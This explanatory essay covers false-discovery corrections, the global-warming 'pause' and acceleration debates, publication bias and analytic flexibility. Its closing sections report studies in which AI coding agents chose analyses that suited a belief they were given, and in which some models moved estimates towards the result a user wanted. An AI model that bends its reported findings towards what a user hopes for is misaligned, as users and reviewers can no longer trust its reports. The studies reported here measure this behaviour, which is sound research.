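The false-discovery-rate correction allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. In the usual version, from the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies 0.0025 by each rank to get its threshold. The team then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. Here four regions pass. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5%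 of findings accepted this way will be false.

The second method suits a team that wants a list of regions to study further. Bonferroni is the fairer standard when someone presents one striking region as proof that an assessment is wrong. Both methods require knowing how many tests were run, and neither can correct for tests a paper leaves out or for other choices its authors made after seeing the data.

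### Did global warming pause after 1998?

1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures. Surface warming then seemed to slow for more than a decade. Risbey (2018) reports that more than two hundred articles in the climate literature discussed a "pause" or "hiatus". Many tried to explain the slow warming. The statistical dispute is over whether the underlying trend had changed.

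Short temperature records are weak tests of a trend. From 1972 to 2000 the world warmed by about 0.17°C per decade, and individual years typically strayed from the trend by about 0.1°C. If the trend and the variability stayed the same and each year's deviation were independent, a 10-year record would show statistically significant warming only about a third of the time, and about one such record in 16 would show cooling. Ten years without significant warming would therefore be common even on a steadily warming planet. A 30-year record would almost always show significant warming.

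The pause looked more impressive than that, because some comparisons found the recent trend significantly lower than the earlier one. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined the claim for the periods 2001–2014 and 2000–2012. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, warming fell from 0.17°C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03°C per decade in 2001–2014. A trend that low would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in a single 14-year period drawn at random, but people noticed 2001–2014 because its trend was low.

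To estimate how often steady warming would produce at least one slow period like the observed one somewhere in the record, Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for 1972–2014 with a constant trend and random noise of the observed size. They searched each for a 14-year stretch with a trend as low as the real one.

| Temperature record and period | Chance of so low a trend somewhere in the record |
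|---|---|
| HadCRUT4, 2001–2014 | 31% |
| GISTEMP (NASA), 2001–2014 | 73% |
| HadCRUT4, 2000–2012 | 65% |
| GISTEMP (NASA), 2000–2012 | 96% |

The multiple-testing formula is roughly right for the first row. The record contains 30 different 14-year periods, and 30 independent tests, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 45% of the time. The simulated figure is lower, at 31%, because the periods overlap and so share most of their data. But 31% is still far too high for the slowdown to count as significant, and it may be an underestimate, since people also chose the 14-year length after seeing the data.

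A trend that starts in 1998 has the same problem, and its exceptionally hot first year also pulls it down. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study that took 1998 as the date of the change, without any penalty for choosing it, and still couldn't distinguish the trends before and after.

The pause was therefore no evidence against continued warming. The underlying trend may still have slowed modestly, because tests on such short periods could easily miss a change that small. The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 then each set a new heat record in most datasets. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the same standard to those years and concluded that three records in a row weren't evidence of acceleration either.

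### Has global warming accelerated?

Since the extreme heat of 2023 and 2024, researchers have argued about whether warming has sped up. Evidence of acceleration wouldn't contradict the IPCC, whose standard scenarios include some. But people who want to show more warming can make the same statistical mistake.

Beaulieu and colleagues tested four temperature records up to 2023 with a method that accounts for uncertainty about when a change began. They found a change in the warming rate around 1970 but no later change. In the HadCRUT record, the biggest contrast came at 2012, when the rate rose from 0.19°C to 0.29°C per decade, about 53%. With so few years of data after 2012, the rate would have had to more than double for the change to be statistically significant. They also estimated that a 35% increase starting around 2010 would not become detectable until about 2035.

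Their null result is therefore weak evidence that warming hasn't accelerated, and they said it would be naive to rule out a surge. In slides for a 2025 talk at NISS, a US statistics institute, they reported that people on social media had widely used the paper to support "unrelated and counterfactual claims".

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, repeated the test with data for 2024 and again found nothing significant in the raw temperatures. They then subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, which removes much of the noise and increases the test's power. In the adjusted data, they found an acceleration in all five datasets with over 98% confidence, starting in 2013 or 2014. Because they picked the year of the change from the data, they used simulations to set a stricter threshold for significance, which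 avoided the mistake behind the pause.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the methods generally sound but points out that the adjustment cannot remove natural variability perfectly and that the significance tests ignore this uncertainty. The 98% is therefore probably somewhat too high. Foster and Rahmstorf also found that without 2023 and 2024, only two of the five datasets reached 95%.

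In *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming*, Reschenhofer (2026) says he thinks warming is accelerating, but that confirming it takes "a bit of data snooping", because each new study builds on earlier ones that used almost the same data. No adjustment can solve this problem. Anyone designing a test today already knows that recent years were hot, so only future years can provide a completely fresh test.

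To find when acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, repeated a test on 432 periods that all began in 1970, each ending a month later than the last. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value of about 0.0001 for each period, which is needlessly strict when the periods share nearly all their data. Vera-Valdés instead used simulated records to find how large the strongest of the 432 results would be by chance. With this correction and adjustments for El Niño and the sun, acceleration became detectable in 2023 or 2024 in three datasets and wasn't yet detectable in the other two.

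Jin and Pu, who made the largest recent claim, did much less to correct for their search. Their abstract, quoted by Sinclair (2026) in *Big if True*, reports a "statistically significant doubling", with warming of 0.40°C per decade in 2011–2025 against 0.20°C in 1971–2025. In *How not to detect warming acceleration* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather explains that they tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015 and chose 2011 because the contrast there was the largest and most significant. As far as he could tell from the paper, they did not correct for this. To see how much it mattered, he simulated 5,000 records with steady warming and searched them the same way. Between 22% and 34% showed a "significant" acceleration, depending on how he compared the trends, when a proper test would have flagged at most 5%.

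Jin and Pu also fitted two lines without requiring the second to start where the first ended. The recent line starts 0.11°C too low, which makes it steeper. When Hausfather joined the lines, the estimated recent warming rate fell from about 0.41°C to 0.32°C per decade. Jin and Pu found significance in all five datasets they used, but this adds little evidence because the datasets rely largely on the same thermometers.

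Hausfather still agrees that warming has sped up. When he ran the stricter test on raw data through 2025, he got a p-value of 0.06 for the average of six datasets, just short of significance. The p-value fell below 0.001 when the model included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. He also considers the physical case for acceleration fairly strong, because countries have cut the aerosol pollution that used to cool the planet while greenhouse gas emissions have stayed near record highs.

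Evidence from outside the surface record is especially valuable here because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of dividing year. Responding to the 2024 paper, an expert told the Science Media Centre that satellites and ocean measurements already showed a steady increase in the Earth's heating rate. According to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*, the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy it absorbs and loses to space, has doubled in recent decades and is at a record high. Beaulieu and colleagues note that if such evidence fixed the date of a change in advance, a smaller change in surface temperatures would be detectable.

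Some acceleration is therefore likely, though Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was still less sure in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*. The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* cites two other estimates of the recent rate, both 0.27°C per decade, well above the old rate of just under 0.2°C but well below Jin and Pu's 0.40°C.

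## Does publication bias favour the consensus or its challengers?

Chance affects what researchers find, and publication decisions then determine which findings readers see. Those decisions can favour either the consensus or its challengers. People who doubt the consensus on global warming often say that journals reject papers that challenge it. Their opponents can answer that editors like surprises, so a paper that overturns an accepted view should be easier to publish than another confirmation. Which side benefits depends largely on what a result must differ from to be published, and the two main possibilities are zero and the accepted view.

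Suppose journals publish only results that differ significantly from one of these. The table shows the effect of each rule in the two earlier examples where the consensus was right: the 200 teams looking for an effect of the full moon on hospital admissions, and the 100 trials, each with 80% power, of a drug that works.

| Case | Journals take only results that differ from zero | Journals take only results that differ from the accepted view |
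|---|---|---|
| Full moon, no effect | About 10 papers, all of which contradict the consensus | The same 10 papers |
| Drug, real effect | About 80 papers, all of which support the consensus | About 5 papers, all of which contradict the consensus on the size of the effect |

For the moon, the accepted view is that the effect is zero, so the two rules hide the same studies and readers see only false alarms. For the drug, the rules have opposite results. The first hides the 20 trials that a critic could have cited. The second hides nearly every trial except flukes, about half of which put the effect at more than 1.7 times its true size and the other half at less than a third of it.

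### What if journals published only surprises?

De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated a science that works by the second rule. The true effect is 0.3 times the standard deviation among individuals, and every study has 50 subjects. A study is published only if its result differs significantly from the average of all the studies already published, or from zero if there are none. They ran the simulation until 40 studies had been published, and repeated it 5,000 times.

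With 50 subjects, a result has to be at least 0.277 away from the running average to be published. The first published result is therefore almost always above 0.277, and it averages about 0.40, which is too high. If the running average is 0.40, the next result has to be below about 0.12 or above about 0.68, and the low result is over 25 times as likely. So the second paper usually contradicts the first and is too low. After a few more swings, the average settles close to 0.3.

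From then on, only about one study in 20 gets published, because that is how often chance produces a significant difference from a correct value. Each of these papers reports an effect below about 0.02 or above about 0.58, and nobody publishes a result near the correct value of 0.3. Someone who read the five latest papers would find that all five differed significantly from the consensus, though the consensus was right and every researcher had been honest and careful.

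The papers are still informative as a set. If the running average is correct, about as many new papers fall above it as below. If it has drifted up to 0.35, about five in six fall below it and pull it back. The average can therefore become accurate even when each paper is badly wrong. But a reader benefits only if she sees all the papers and averages them instead of counting how many disagree with the consensus.

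De Winter and Happee also tried the first rule, under which researchers keep testing against zero whatever earlier studies found. The average settled at about 0.4 instead of the true 0.3 and stayed there. About 44% of studies found effects too small to be significant and went unpublished, so they couldn't pull the average down. In this case, publication bias preserves a mistaken consensus about the size of the effect.

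Their most controversial conclusion was that publishing only surprises can be good for science. After 40 publications, the average was closer to the truth under the surprise rule than when journals published everything, which took 68 publications to do as well. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results*, replied that the comparison should count all the studies conducted, not just those published. The surprise rule requires about 704 studies on average to fill 40 publications, and the other 664 or so are wasted.

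| Measure | Publish everything | Publish only surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the average after 40 publications | 0.0222 | 0.0170 |
| Typical error of the average after about 704 studies | 0.0053 | 0.0170 |
| Standard error that a reviewer would calculate from 40 publications | 0.023 | 0.051 |

De Winter and Happee reported the first two rows, which come from the original simulation. They preferred to judge by the number of publications because reviewers and editors have limited time. Van Assen and colleagues added the third row. Only someone running thousands of simulations can know the typical error. A real reviewer has one set of papers, and under the surprise rule those papers disagree so much that her estimate looks more than twice as uncertain. She may also conclude that the effect itself varies, and look for reasons why it was strong in one laboratory and absent in another,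 when the difference was due only to chance.

The surprise rule did even worse when there was no effect. Van Assen and colleagues had researchers keep running studies until they could rule out an effect of 0.2 or more. If journals published everything, this took fewer than 4 studies on average. If they published only surprises, it took about 114 studies, of which about 8 were published.

Van Assen and colleagues have the stronger argument, since running a study usually costs far more than publishing it. De Winter and Happee didn't recommend selective publication in practice either. Their result depends on researchers always testing against the latest average, which they thought was probably unrealistic in many fields. When their simulated researchers overlooked just the three most recent papers, the early swings were larger and lasted longer.

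### The Proteus phenomenon

Some fields do swing back and forth as the simulation did, although no journal compares each submission with a running average. John Ioannidis, a physician who studies the reliability of medical research, and his colleague Thomas Trikalinos named this the Proteus phenomenon, after the shape-changing Greek sea god. Ioannidis (2006) writes in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* that the first paper on a question may report an extravagant effect, and the next a large effect that contradicts it. Later results fall in between. He suggests that journals first favour impressive findings, and then perhaps favour strong contradictions over replications and inconclusive results.

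One of his examples began in 1994, when *Nature* put the discovery of an "osteoporosis gene" on its cover. The researchers had tested a few hundred people and concluded that variants of one gene, for the vitamin D receptor, explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. Three years later the team admitted a laboratory error and reported a weaker link. More than 100 other studies followed, most of them small. One very large study found a significant link in the opposite direction. A collaboration with about 100 times as many subjects as the original study then found no link with bone density or fractures. The large contradictory study had therefore given good reason to doubt the original claim, but its own finding didn't hold up either.

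*Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon for Multiple Datasets with Similar Bias* (Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis, 2011) measured this in research on the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, using 1,167 published results on 102 genetic variants. Nobody can count unpublished results directly, but if journals reject weak results, the published ones will have a gap where the weak results should be. Most variants had too few studies to show such a gap, so Pfeiffer and colleagues assumed that the bias was the same for all variants but allowed each to have a different true effect.

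A result counted as non-significant if it was less than 1.64 standard errors from zero, a slightly looser standard for significance than usual. Among first studies of a variant, a non-significant result was only 44% as likely to be published as a significant one (95% interval 32% to 63%). Among later studies, it was 84% as likely (66% to 107%), so there may have been no bias by then.

The Proteus phenomenon showed up in replications published within two years of the first study. A non-significant replication was 73% as likely to be published if it pointed in the same direction as the first study as it was if it pointed the other way (55% to 96%). Suppose 100 non-significant replications agree with the first study and 100 oppose it. If all the opposing ones are published, along with 73 of those that agree, a reader would think that 58% of non-significant replications opposed the first study,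 when the true share was 50%.

That gives challengers a modest advantage, considerably smaller than the one that significant first studies enjoyed. The accepted view in these cases also often came from a single paper, a year or two old, so we can learn little from the Alzheimer's data about how journals treat challenges to views that researchers have agreed on for decades. Ioannidis thinks that early refutations attract attention, but that once a field has moved on, few people bother to publish rebuttals of its old claims, which stay in the literature unchallenged.

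### When the missing papers are the contrary ones

Publication bias probably depends more often on whether a result differs from zero than on how it compares with the consensus. Van Assen and colleagues cite a survey in which about 95% of psychology papers reported positive results, far more than the generally low power of psychology studies could produce. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) measured the preference for significant results using studies that other teams had repeated. If journals published every result, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a significant original with a non-significant repeat would be about as common as the reverse. It was far more common in experimental economics and psychology, and they estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones.

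They found a weaker preference in research on the minimum wage. Studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies that found no significant effect. Simple supply-and-demand theory predicts a loss of jobs, so this bias favoured the traditional view. In studies of whether mass treatment for intestinal worms increases children's weight, non-significant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no preference.

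Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a preference for positive results can turn a false claim into an accepted fact. In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their belief after each paper as if every result had been published, and research stops when they are nearly certain that the claim is true or that it is false. Under these rules, true claims almost always win acceptance, but false ones often do too.

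Suppose a claim is false, and each test of it has a 5% chance of a false positive and would have 60% power if the claim were true. Out of 1,000 tests, 50 will be positive and 950 negative. If journals publish all the positive results but only one in ten negative ones, readers see 50 positive papers and 95 negative ones. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60% against 5%), so readers multiply the claim's odds by 12. A negative result is about 2.4 times as likely if the claim is false (95% against 40%), so they divide the odds by 2.4. One positive paper and two negative ones therefore roughly double the odds, so the false claim keeps gaining support even though about two-thirds of the published papers contradict it.

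A reader who knew about the missing papers would reach the opposite conclusion. With this filter, only about 6% of published tests of a true claim would be negative, compared with about 66% for a false claim. She should divide the odds that the claim is true by about 10 for each negative paper and multiply them by only 2.7 for each positive one. The same three papers would take her from even odds to about 40 to 1 against the claim. So in a field that suppresses contrary results, a contrary paper deserves much more weight than its statistics alone would justify.

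For tests like these, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim would probably be accepted as true unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The actual rate can be lower. They cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, three were published as negative and another five were published with their results recast as positive. Readers can't fix this by demanding more evidence before they accept a claim, because if the average new paper moves them towards the wrong conclusion, more papers will move them further towards it.

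Many of the missing papers may never have reached an editor. Nissen and colleagues point to several studies that attribute much of the gap to researchers who never wrote up their null results, though those researchers may have been guessing what journals wanted. A scientist who complains that contrary work rarely appears may be right even if journals have rejected few such papers.

In the model, the more negative results journals publish, the fewer false claims win acceptance. A preference for results that challenge accepted claims can also make up for some of the damage done by a preference for positive results. Nissen and colleagues tried a version in which negative results become easier to publish as readers become more convinced of a claim. If a negative result has a 10% chance of being published when nobody believes the claim, that chance rises to 55% when readers think the claim is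 as likely as not and 91% when they are 90% sure of it. Far fewer false claims won acceptance in this version, though some still did. Negative results may have become easier to publish in a similar way in evolutionary biology, where the first papers on whether animals with more symmetrical bodies have more success in mating all reported strong links, and negative findings became more common as the idea became established.

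Nissen and colleagues warn against using their model to attack the evidence for human-caused climate change. They had in mind small facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies, whereas climate change has an enormous literature and well-funded opponents with every reason to publish contrary evidence. This is their judgement rather than a result of the model, but it seems right. Some of the most important climate evidence also isn't subject to selective publication, because the organisations that keep the global temperature records update them every month, whether the month was warm or cold.

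### Should journals prefer surprising findings?

Editors can have good reasons to publish selectively. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, treat a journal as a service to people who have to make decisions and can't read everything. Each paper takes some of their attention, which is wasted if the paper doesn't change their decision. The journal should therefore publish a study only if it would change their decision enough to be worth the attention.

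Suppose doctors expect a drug to lower blood pressure by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a new study has a standard error of 2. Since the study is as precise as their existing estimate, they should move that estimate halfway to the study's result. If a paper is worth reading only when it moves the estimate by at least 1 point, a journal should publish results below 8 or above 12. If the standard error were 4, doctors should move only a fifth of the way, and a result would have to be below 5 or above 15 to be worth publishing.

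This is a test against the accepted view, so a null result is one that leaves that view unchanged. For these doctors, that means a study that finds a 10-point reduction, while a study that finds no reduction is news. When the decision is a simple yes or no, the rule can become one-sided. If hospitals already use a treatment, the journal should publish only evidence strong enough to make them stop, so every paper it publishes will challenge the consensus.

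But Frankel and Kasy also prove that if a journal takes any account of a study's findings when deciding what to publish, its published estimates will be biased for at least some true effects. In the worst case, a drug has no effect and the journal publishes only results that differ significantly from zero, so none of the published 95% confidence intervals contains the true effect. Such a journal may still be a good guide to decisions, but readers shouldn't take its individual estimates at face value.

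They also find that confirmations are useful if decision-makers expect more evidence later. A precise study that finds what everybody expected changes nothing today, but it makes a later noisy study less likely to mislead people. Such a confirmation is most valuable when the next study will be moderately precise, because a very precise one will be close to the truth anyway, and a very noisy one will hardly change anybody's mind.

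The rule reverses for a journal that wants its published estimates to be as close to the truth as possible, a case Frankel and Kasy consider in their online appendix (2020). That journal should print results near the accepted value and reject extreme ones, which are more likely to be flukes. Frankel and Kasy also consider studies with hidden flaws, such as a coding error. If nobody can see how reliable a study is, a very surprising result is a sign that something went wrong, and it may change minds less than a moderately surprising one. An editor who turns down a paper that attributes all of global warming to the sun may therefore be trying to avoid printing a mistake rather than to protect the consensus. The effect on the literature is the same either way, and the loss is large if the paper is right.

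Surprise rules can also change which studies researchers carry out, and how. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, consider researchers who weigh the cost of a study against the value of publishing it. If a study costs a researcher half of what a publication is worth to her, she won't do it unless she has at least an even chance of getting it published. Frankel and Kasy's rule still works if studies are cheap enough. If they are expensive, the journal has to publish some unsurprising results or accept a cheaper, less accurate kind of study. Journals in fields that rely on satellites or large clinical trials should therefore publish more confirmations than a pure surprise rule would allow.

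Jagadeesan and Viviano then let researchers in their model adjust their results. If the journal publishes every result of 12 or more, a researcher who finds 11.8 has a reason to choose an analysis that gives 12. They find that the journal's best response is to raise the threshold for guaranteed publication, accept results just below it with some probability, and tolerate a limited amount of manipulation. The journal could remove the incentive to manipulate by accepting enough of the results below the threshold or, at the extreme, by ignoring results when deciding what to publish, but it would then publish more papers that change no decisions. In this model, researchers push their results away from what people already believe, so a challenge to the consensus that is only just surprising enough to publish deserves particular suspicion.

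### Which bias should a reader expect?

If the consensus is that there is no effect, publication bias will usually favour challengers, because a significant result differs from both zero and the accepted view, while another null result is uninteresting on both counts. This can make scientists look complacent when they are right. In climate science, the bias can favour alarming findings as well as sceptical ones. If many teams look for trends in the number of tropical cyclones, on which the IPCC has reached no firm conclusion, and journals prefer to publish the teams that find one, readers will see too many reported increases and too many reported decreases.

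Publication bias is more likely to favour the consensus when the consensus is that an effect exists and the evidence comes mainly from small studies testing whether there is any effect at all. Readers then have reason to suspect that the effect is smaller than the literature suggests, and to give extra weight to the few null results that were published. This is common in psychology and in early research on a drug. The best way to check for the bias is a registry that lists trials before anyone knows their results, because it shows how many were never published.

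The direction of publication bias also depends on timing. In a new field, it favours the first striking claim and then that claim's early challengers. Once a claim is well established, the models predict two opposing effects. Confirmations are boring by then, which helps challengers, but referees are also more confident that a challenger must have made a mistake. Which effect is stronger will differ from one journal to another, and for climate research only tests on the published results can settle the question.

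We can still work out how much dissent a bias against challengers could be hiding. Among the papers that took a position in the random sample by Lynas and colleagues, 0.47% rejected human-caused warming. If journals had kept out nine in ten such papers, the true share would have been about 4.5%. Bias on that scale would be a scandal, and one of the missing papers might contain an important argument, but more than 95% of all papers taking a position, including the missing ones, would still have endorsed the consensus.

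## How easily can the same data give the opposite answer?

Before publication bias can affect a result, a researcher has to decide how to analyse her data, and two sensible decisions can lead to different results. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to make such decisions. With enough of it, someone can get a contrary result from the same data that support the consensus, without making an obvious mistake.

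One example is the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In five rounds between 1985 and 2016, the International Social Survey Programme asked about 152,000 people in 46 countries whether governments should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing. An analyst who compares their answers with immigration figures could include the 13 countries in an earlier study, add Eastern Europe, or use every country with data. She can measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or by recent net arrivals (the flow). She also has to decide what to adjust for. A country's social spending may influence attitudes to welfare, but immigration may influence social spending too, so adjusting for spending could remove part of the effect she wants to measure. Finally, she has to choose a model, such as one that compares countries with each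 other (Sweden with the United States, for example) or one that compares each country with itself at different dates.

With seven outcomes (six survey questions and their average), two immigration measures, three sets of countries, four sets of adjustments and two kinds of model, she already has 336 possible analyses, and they don't all agree. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) examined more than 4,000 analyses of these data and found that the measure of immigration mattered most. Other choices being equal, using flows multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by about five, and using stocks divided them by about nine.

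Human researchers disagree in the same way. When 73 teams analysed these data independently, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, drew 20 of those teams at random and found that about 22% of the estimates were significantly negative, 19% significantly positive and the rest not significant, so an advocate on either side could cite real analyses by competent people.

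### Can a result be selected if its author ran only one analysis?

Suppose immigration has no effect on support for welfare. A researcher plots support against the stock of immigrants and then against the flow, sees a clearer pattern for the flow, and tests only that. She can truthfully report that she ran one test, but she would have tested the stock if that plot had looked clearer. If the two measures are independent, her risk of a false alarm is therefore nearly 10% instead of 5%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the stronger result.

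The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem "the garden of forking paths". A p-value is accurate only if the researcher would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. A researcher who drops one country as an outlier, but would have kept it if it had fitted the pattern, breaks that condition even if they ran only one analysis and didn't intend to mislead anyone.

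Researchers' expectations can influence these decisions. A researcher who gets the answer she expected may write it up, while one who gets a surprise looks for a problem, finds a plausible one and fixes it. Both have good reasons for what they did, but neither would have done it if her result had gone the other way.

### How often do reanalyses disagree with the original paper?

The broadest test so far is by Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, chose one claim from each, and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the original data. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Estimates of effect size agreed less well, with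 only 34% of reanalyses coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate and 57% within 0.20.

According to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026), 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, and in about a third of the studies every reanalysis supported the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of doing so, five out of five would support it only 22% of the time, so some studies are much more fragile than others. Observational studies were less robust than experiments, probably because random assignment leaves fewer decisions to make about adjustments. Experienced analysts were as likely to diverge as anyone else.

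Effects also tended to be smaller in the reanalyses. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) gives a mean effect of 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses. Everyone used the same data, so sampling luck can't explain the drop. It suggests that the original researchers favoured analyses that gave larger effects, although a few extreme original results could account for much of the drop in the mean.

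Researchers with no particular reason to want a reversal seldom get one (2% of reanalyses), so a typical dataset doesn't support just any conclusion an honest analyst tries. A contrary paper that reports no effect is far less surprising than one that reports the opposite effect, because null and inconclusive reanalyses were 12 times as common as reversals.

But the 2% comes from reanalysts who each contributed one analysis. An advocate looking for the opposite answer can try a hundred analyses and publish one, so could get it more often. The share of contrary papers in a literature can also differ from 2%. If 50 teams reanalysed a study with average robustness, about 37 would agree with it, 12 would find nothing clear and one would find the opposite, but a journal that prefers surprises might print only the last. Aczel and colleagues also didn't compare the results with an expert consensus.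 If the original paper contradicts the consensus, a reanalysis that reverses it supports the consensus.

The Center for Open Science cautions in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that reforms since 2018 may have made newer papers more reliable. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) attribute some of the disagreement in earlier studies of this kind to avoidable pitfalls rather than equally good choices.

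Economists often agree more closely when they estimate one well-defined effect. Pörtner's *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* describes 146 teams whose central estimates were broadly similar, though the variation among researchers was often as large as the sampling error. The teams agreed less when asked to follow a shared research design, partly because some made errors in following it. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how the teams cleaned and prepared the data, which readers of a paper rarely see.

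### What happened when AI agents had opposing beliefs?

Studies of human teams usually show only the analysis each team reported. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can write and run their own code, leave a record of everything they tried. Miao and colleagues used these records to observe how agents select which analysis to report. They gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Agents on both sides of a question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously.

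Each agent worked through ten rounds of ten analyses and then picked one of the 100 as its main finding. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged in later rounds because they tried different kinds of analysis. Pro-immigration agents, for example, had about twice the odds of using flows, which tend to give positive estimates. The final choice widened the gap further, since on all four questions agents selected an analysis closer to their assigned belief than the average of their last round.

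Notes from two of the agents show them responding differently to similar results, and a referee could accept either response. Both had run a simple comparison across countries and found slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded these as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible, and switched to comparing each country with itself.

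Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were known. The estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 0.028, meaning that for each percentage point of immigration, their estimates of the change in support for welfare were 2.8 percentage points apart. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human one. (Whether ideology influenced the human teams is itself an example of the problem. The first analysis of that project found little association between researchers' prior beliefs and their results, and a later reanalysis found a clear one.)

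The researchers then reassigned the immigration figures at random among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Selection can therefore produce disagreement from noise alone. But the gap was less than half as large as with the real data, so the real data probably contain some patterns that support each side.

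An independent AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 final reports. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of them, with three reviewers per report, and at least two of the three passed 78% of those reports. Before these reviews, another AI agent had checked each report and repaired some statistical errors. The human reviewers agreed with each other only modestly, but reviewers passed reports from both sides of every question. Each agent's 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

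### Why did other studies of AI analysts find smaller effects?

Alizadeh and colleagues gave coding agents the same immigration data and got a different result. They told Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, but the average estimates hardly changed. When directly instructed to select results that fitted this hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates stayed nearly the same. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5.

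Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a similar contrast in about 5,000 runs on three other datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible in the prompt changed the results only modestly, but telling agents to search for support changed them a lot. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, used simulated data on hospital mergers, so they knew the right answer. When the user wrote "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices", several of the strongest models reported much smaller price rises than with neutral wording. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more ways to do an analysis and is better at guessing what the user wants.

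| Study | Addition to the prompt | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A belief, with a reminder before each round | Selected estimates moved towards the belief |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief, given once | No detectable change in average estimates |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | An instruction to select supporting results | One agent's conclusions changed, and its estimates barely did |
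| Bertran and colleagues | A comment on whether the hypothesis was plausible | Modest changes in conclusions |
| Bertran and colleagues | Strong encouragement to search for support | Support rates 34 to 66 points higher than with a sceptical prompt |
| Allen and Peterson | The result that the user wanted | Estimates moved towards it, especially in strong models |

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Miao and colleagues measured the one estimate that each agent selected from 100, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates that an agent produced, so their measure leaves out the effect of selection. Miao and colleagues also reminded the agents of their perspective before every round, told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and compared two opposing beliefs rather than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. In the first round, before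 the agents had much opportunity to select, those in the study by Miao and colleagues barely differed either.

The studies also used different AI models, and none changed these features one at a time, so this explanation is an inference. Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that agents had to estimate, which should reduce flexibility, but Miao and colleagues still found a gap on immigration when they did the same. The most likely interpretation is that a belief matters most when the analyst revises repeatedly and then has to choose a single result, as most researchers do when they write a paper.

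### How unusual is the reported result?

A p-value takes the choice of analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value (m for "multiverse"), which measures how much a result depends on that choice. To calculate it, one collects a large number of defensible analyses of the same data and sees where the reported result falls among them:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it).

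If only 10 of 1,000 defensible analyses give a result as high as the published one, m is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. In the immigration data, one human team reported a negative effect about 12 standard errors from zero, so its p-value was tiny and the result was very unlikely to be sampling error. But only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that negative, so its m-value was 0.03 and very few other analysts would have reported it.

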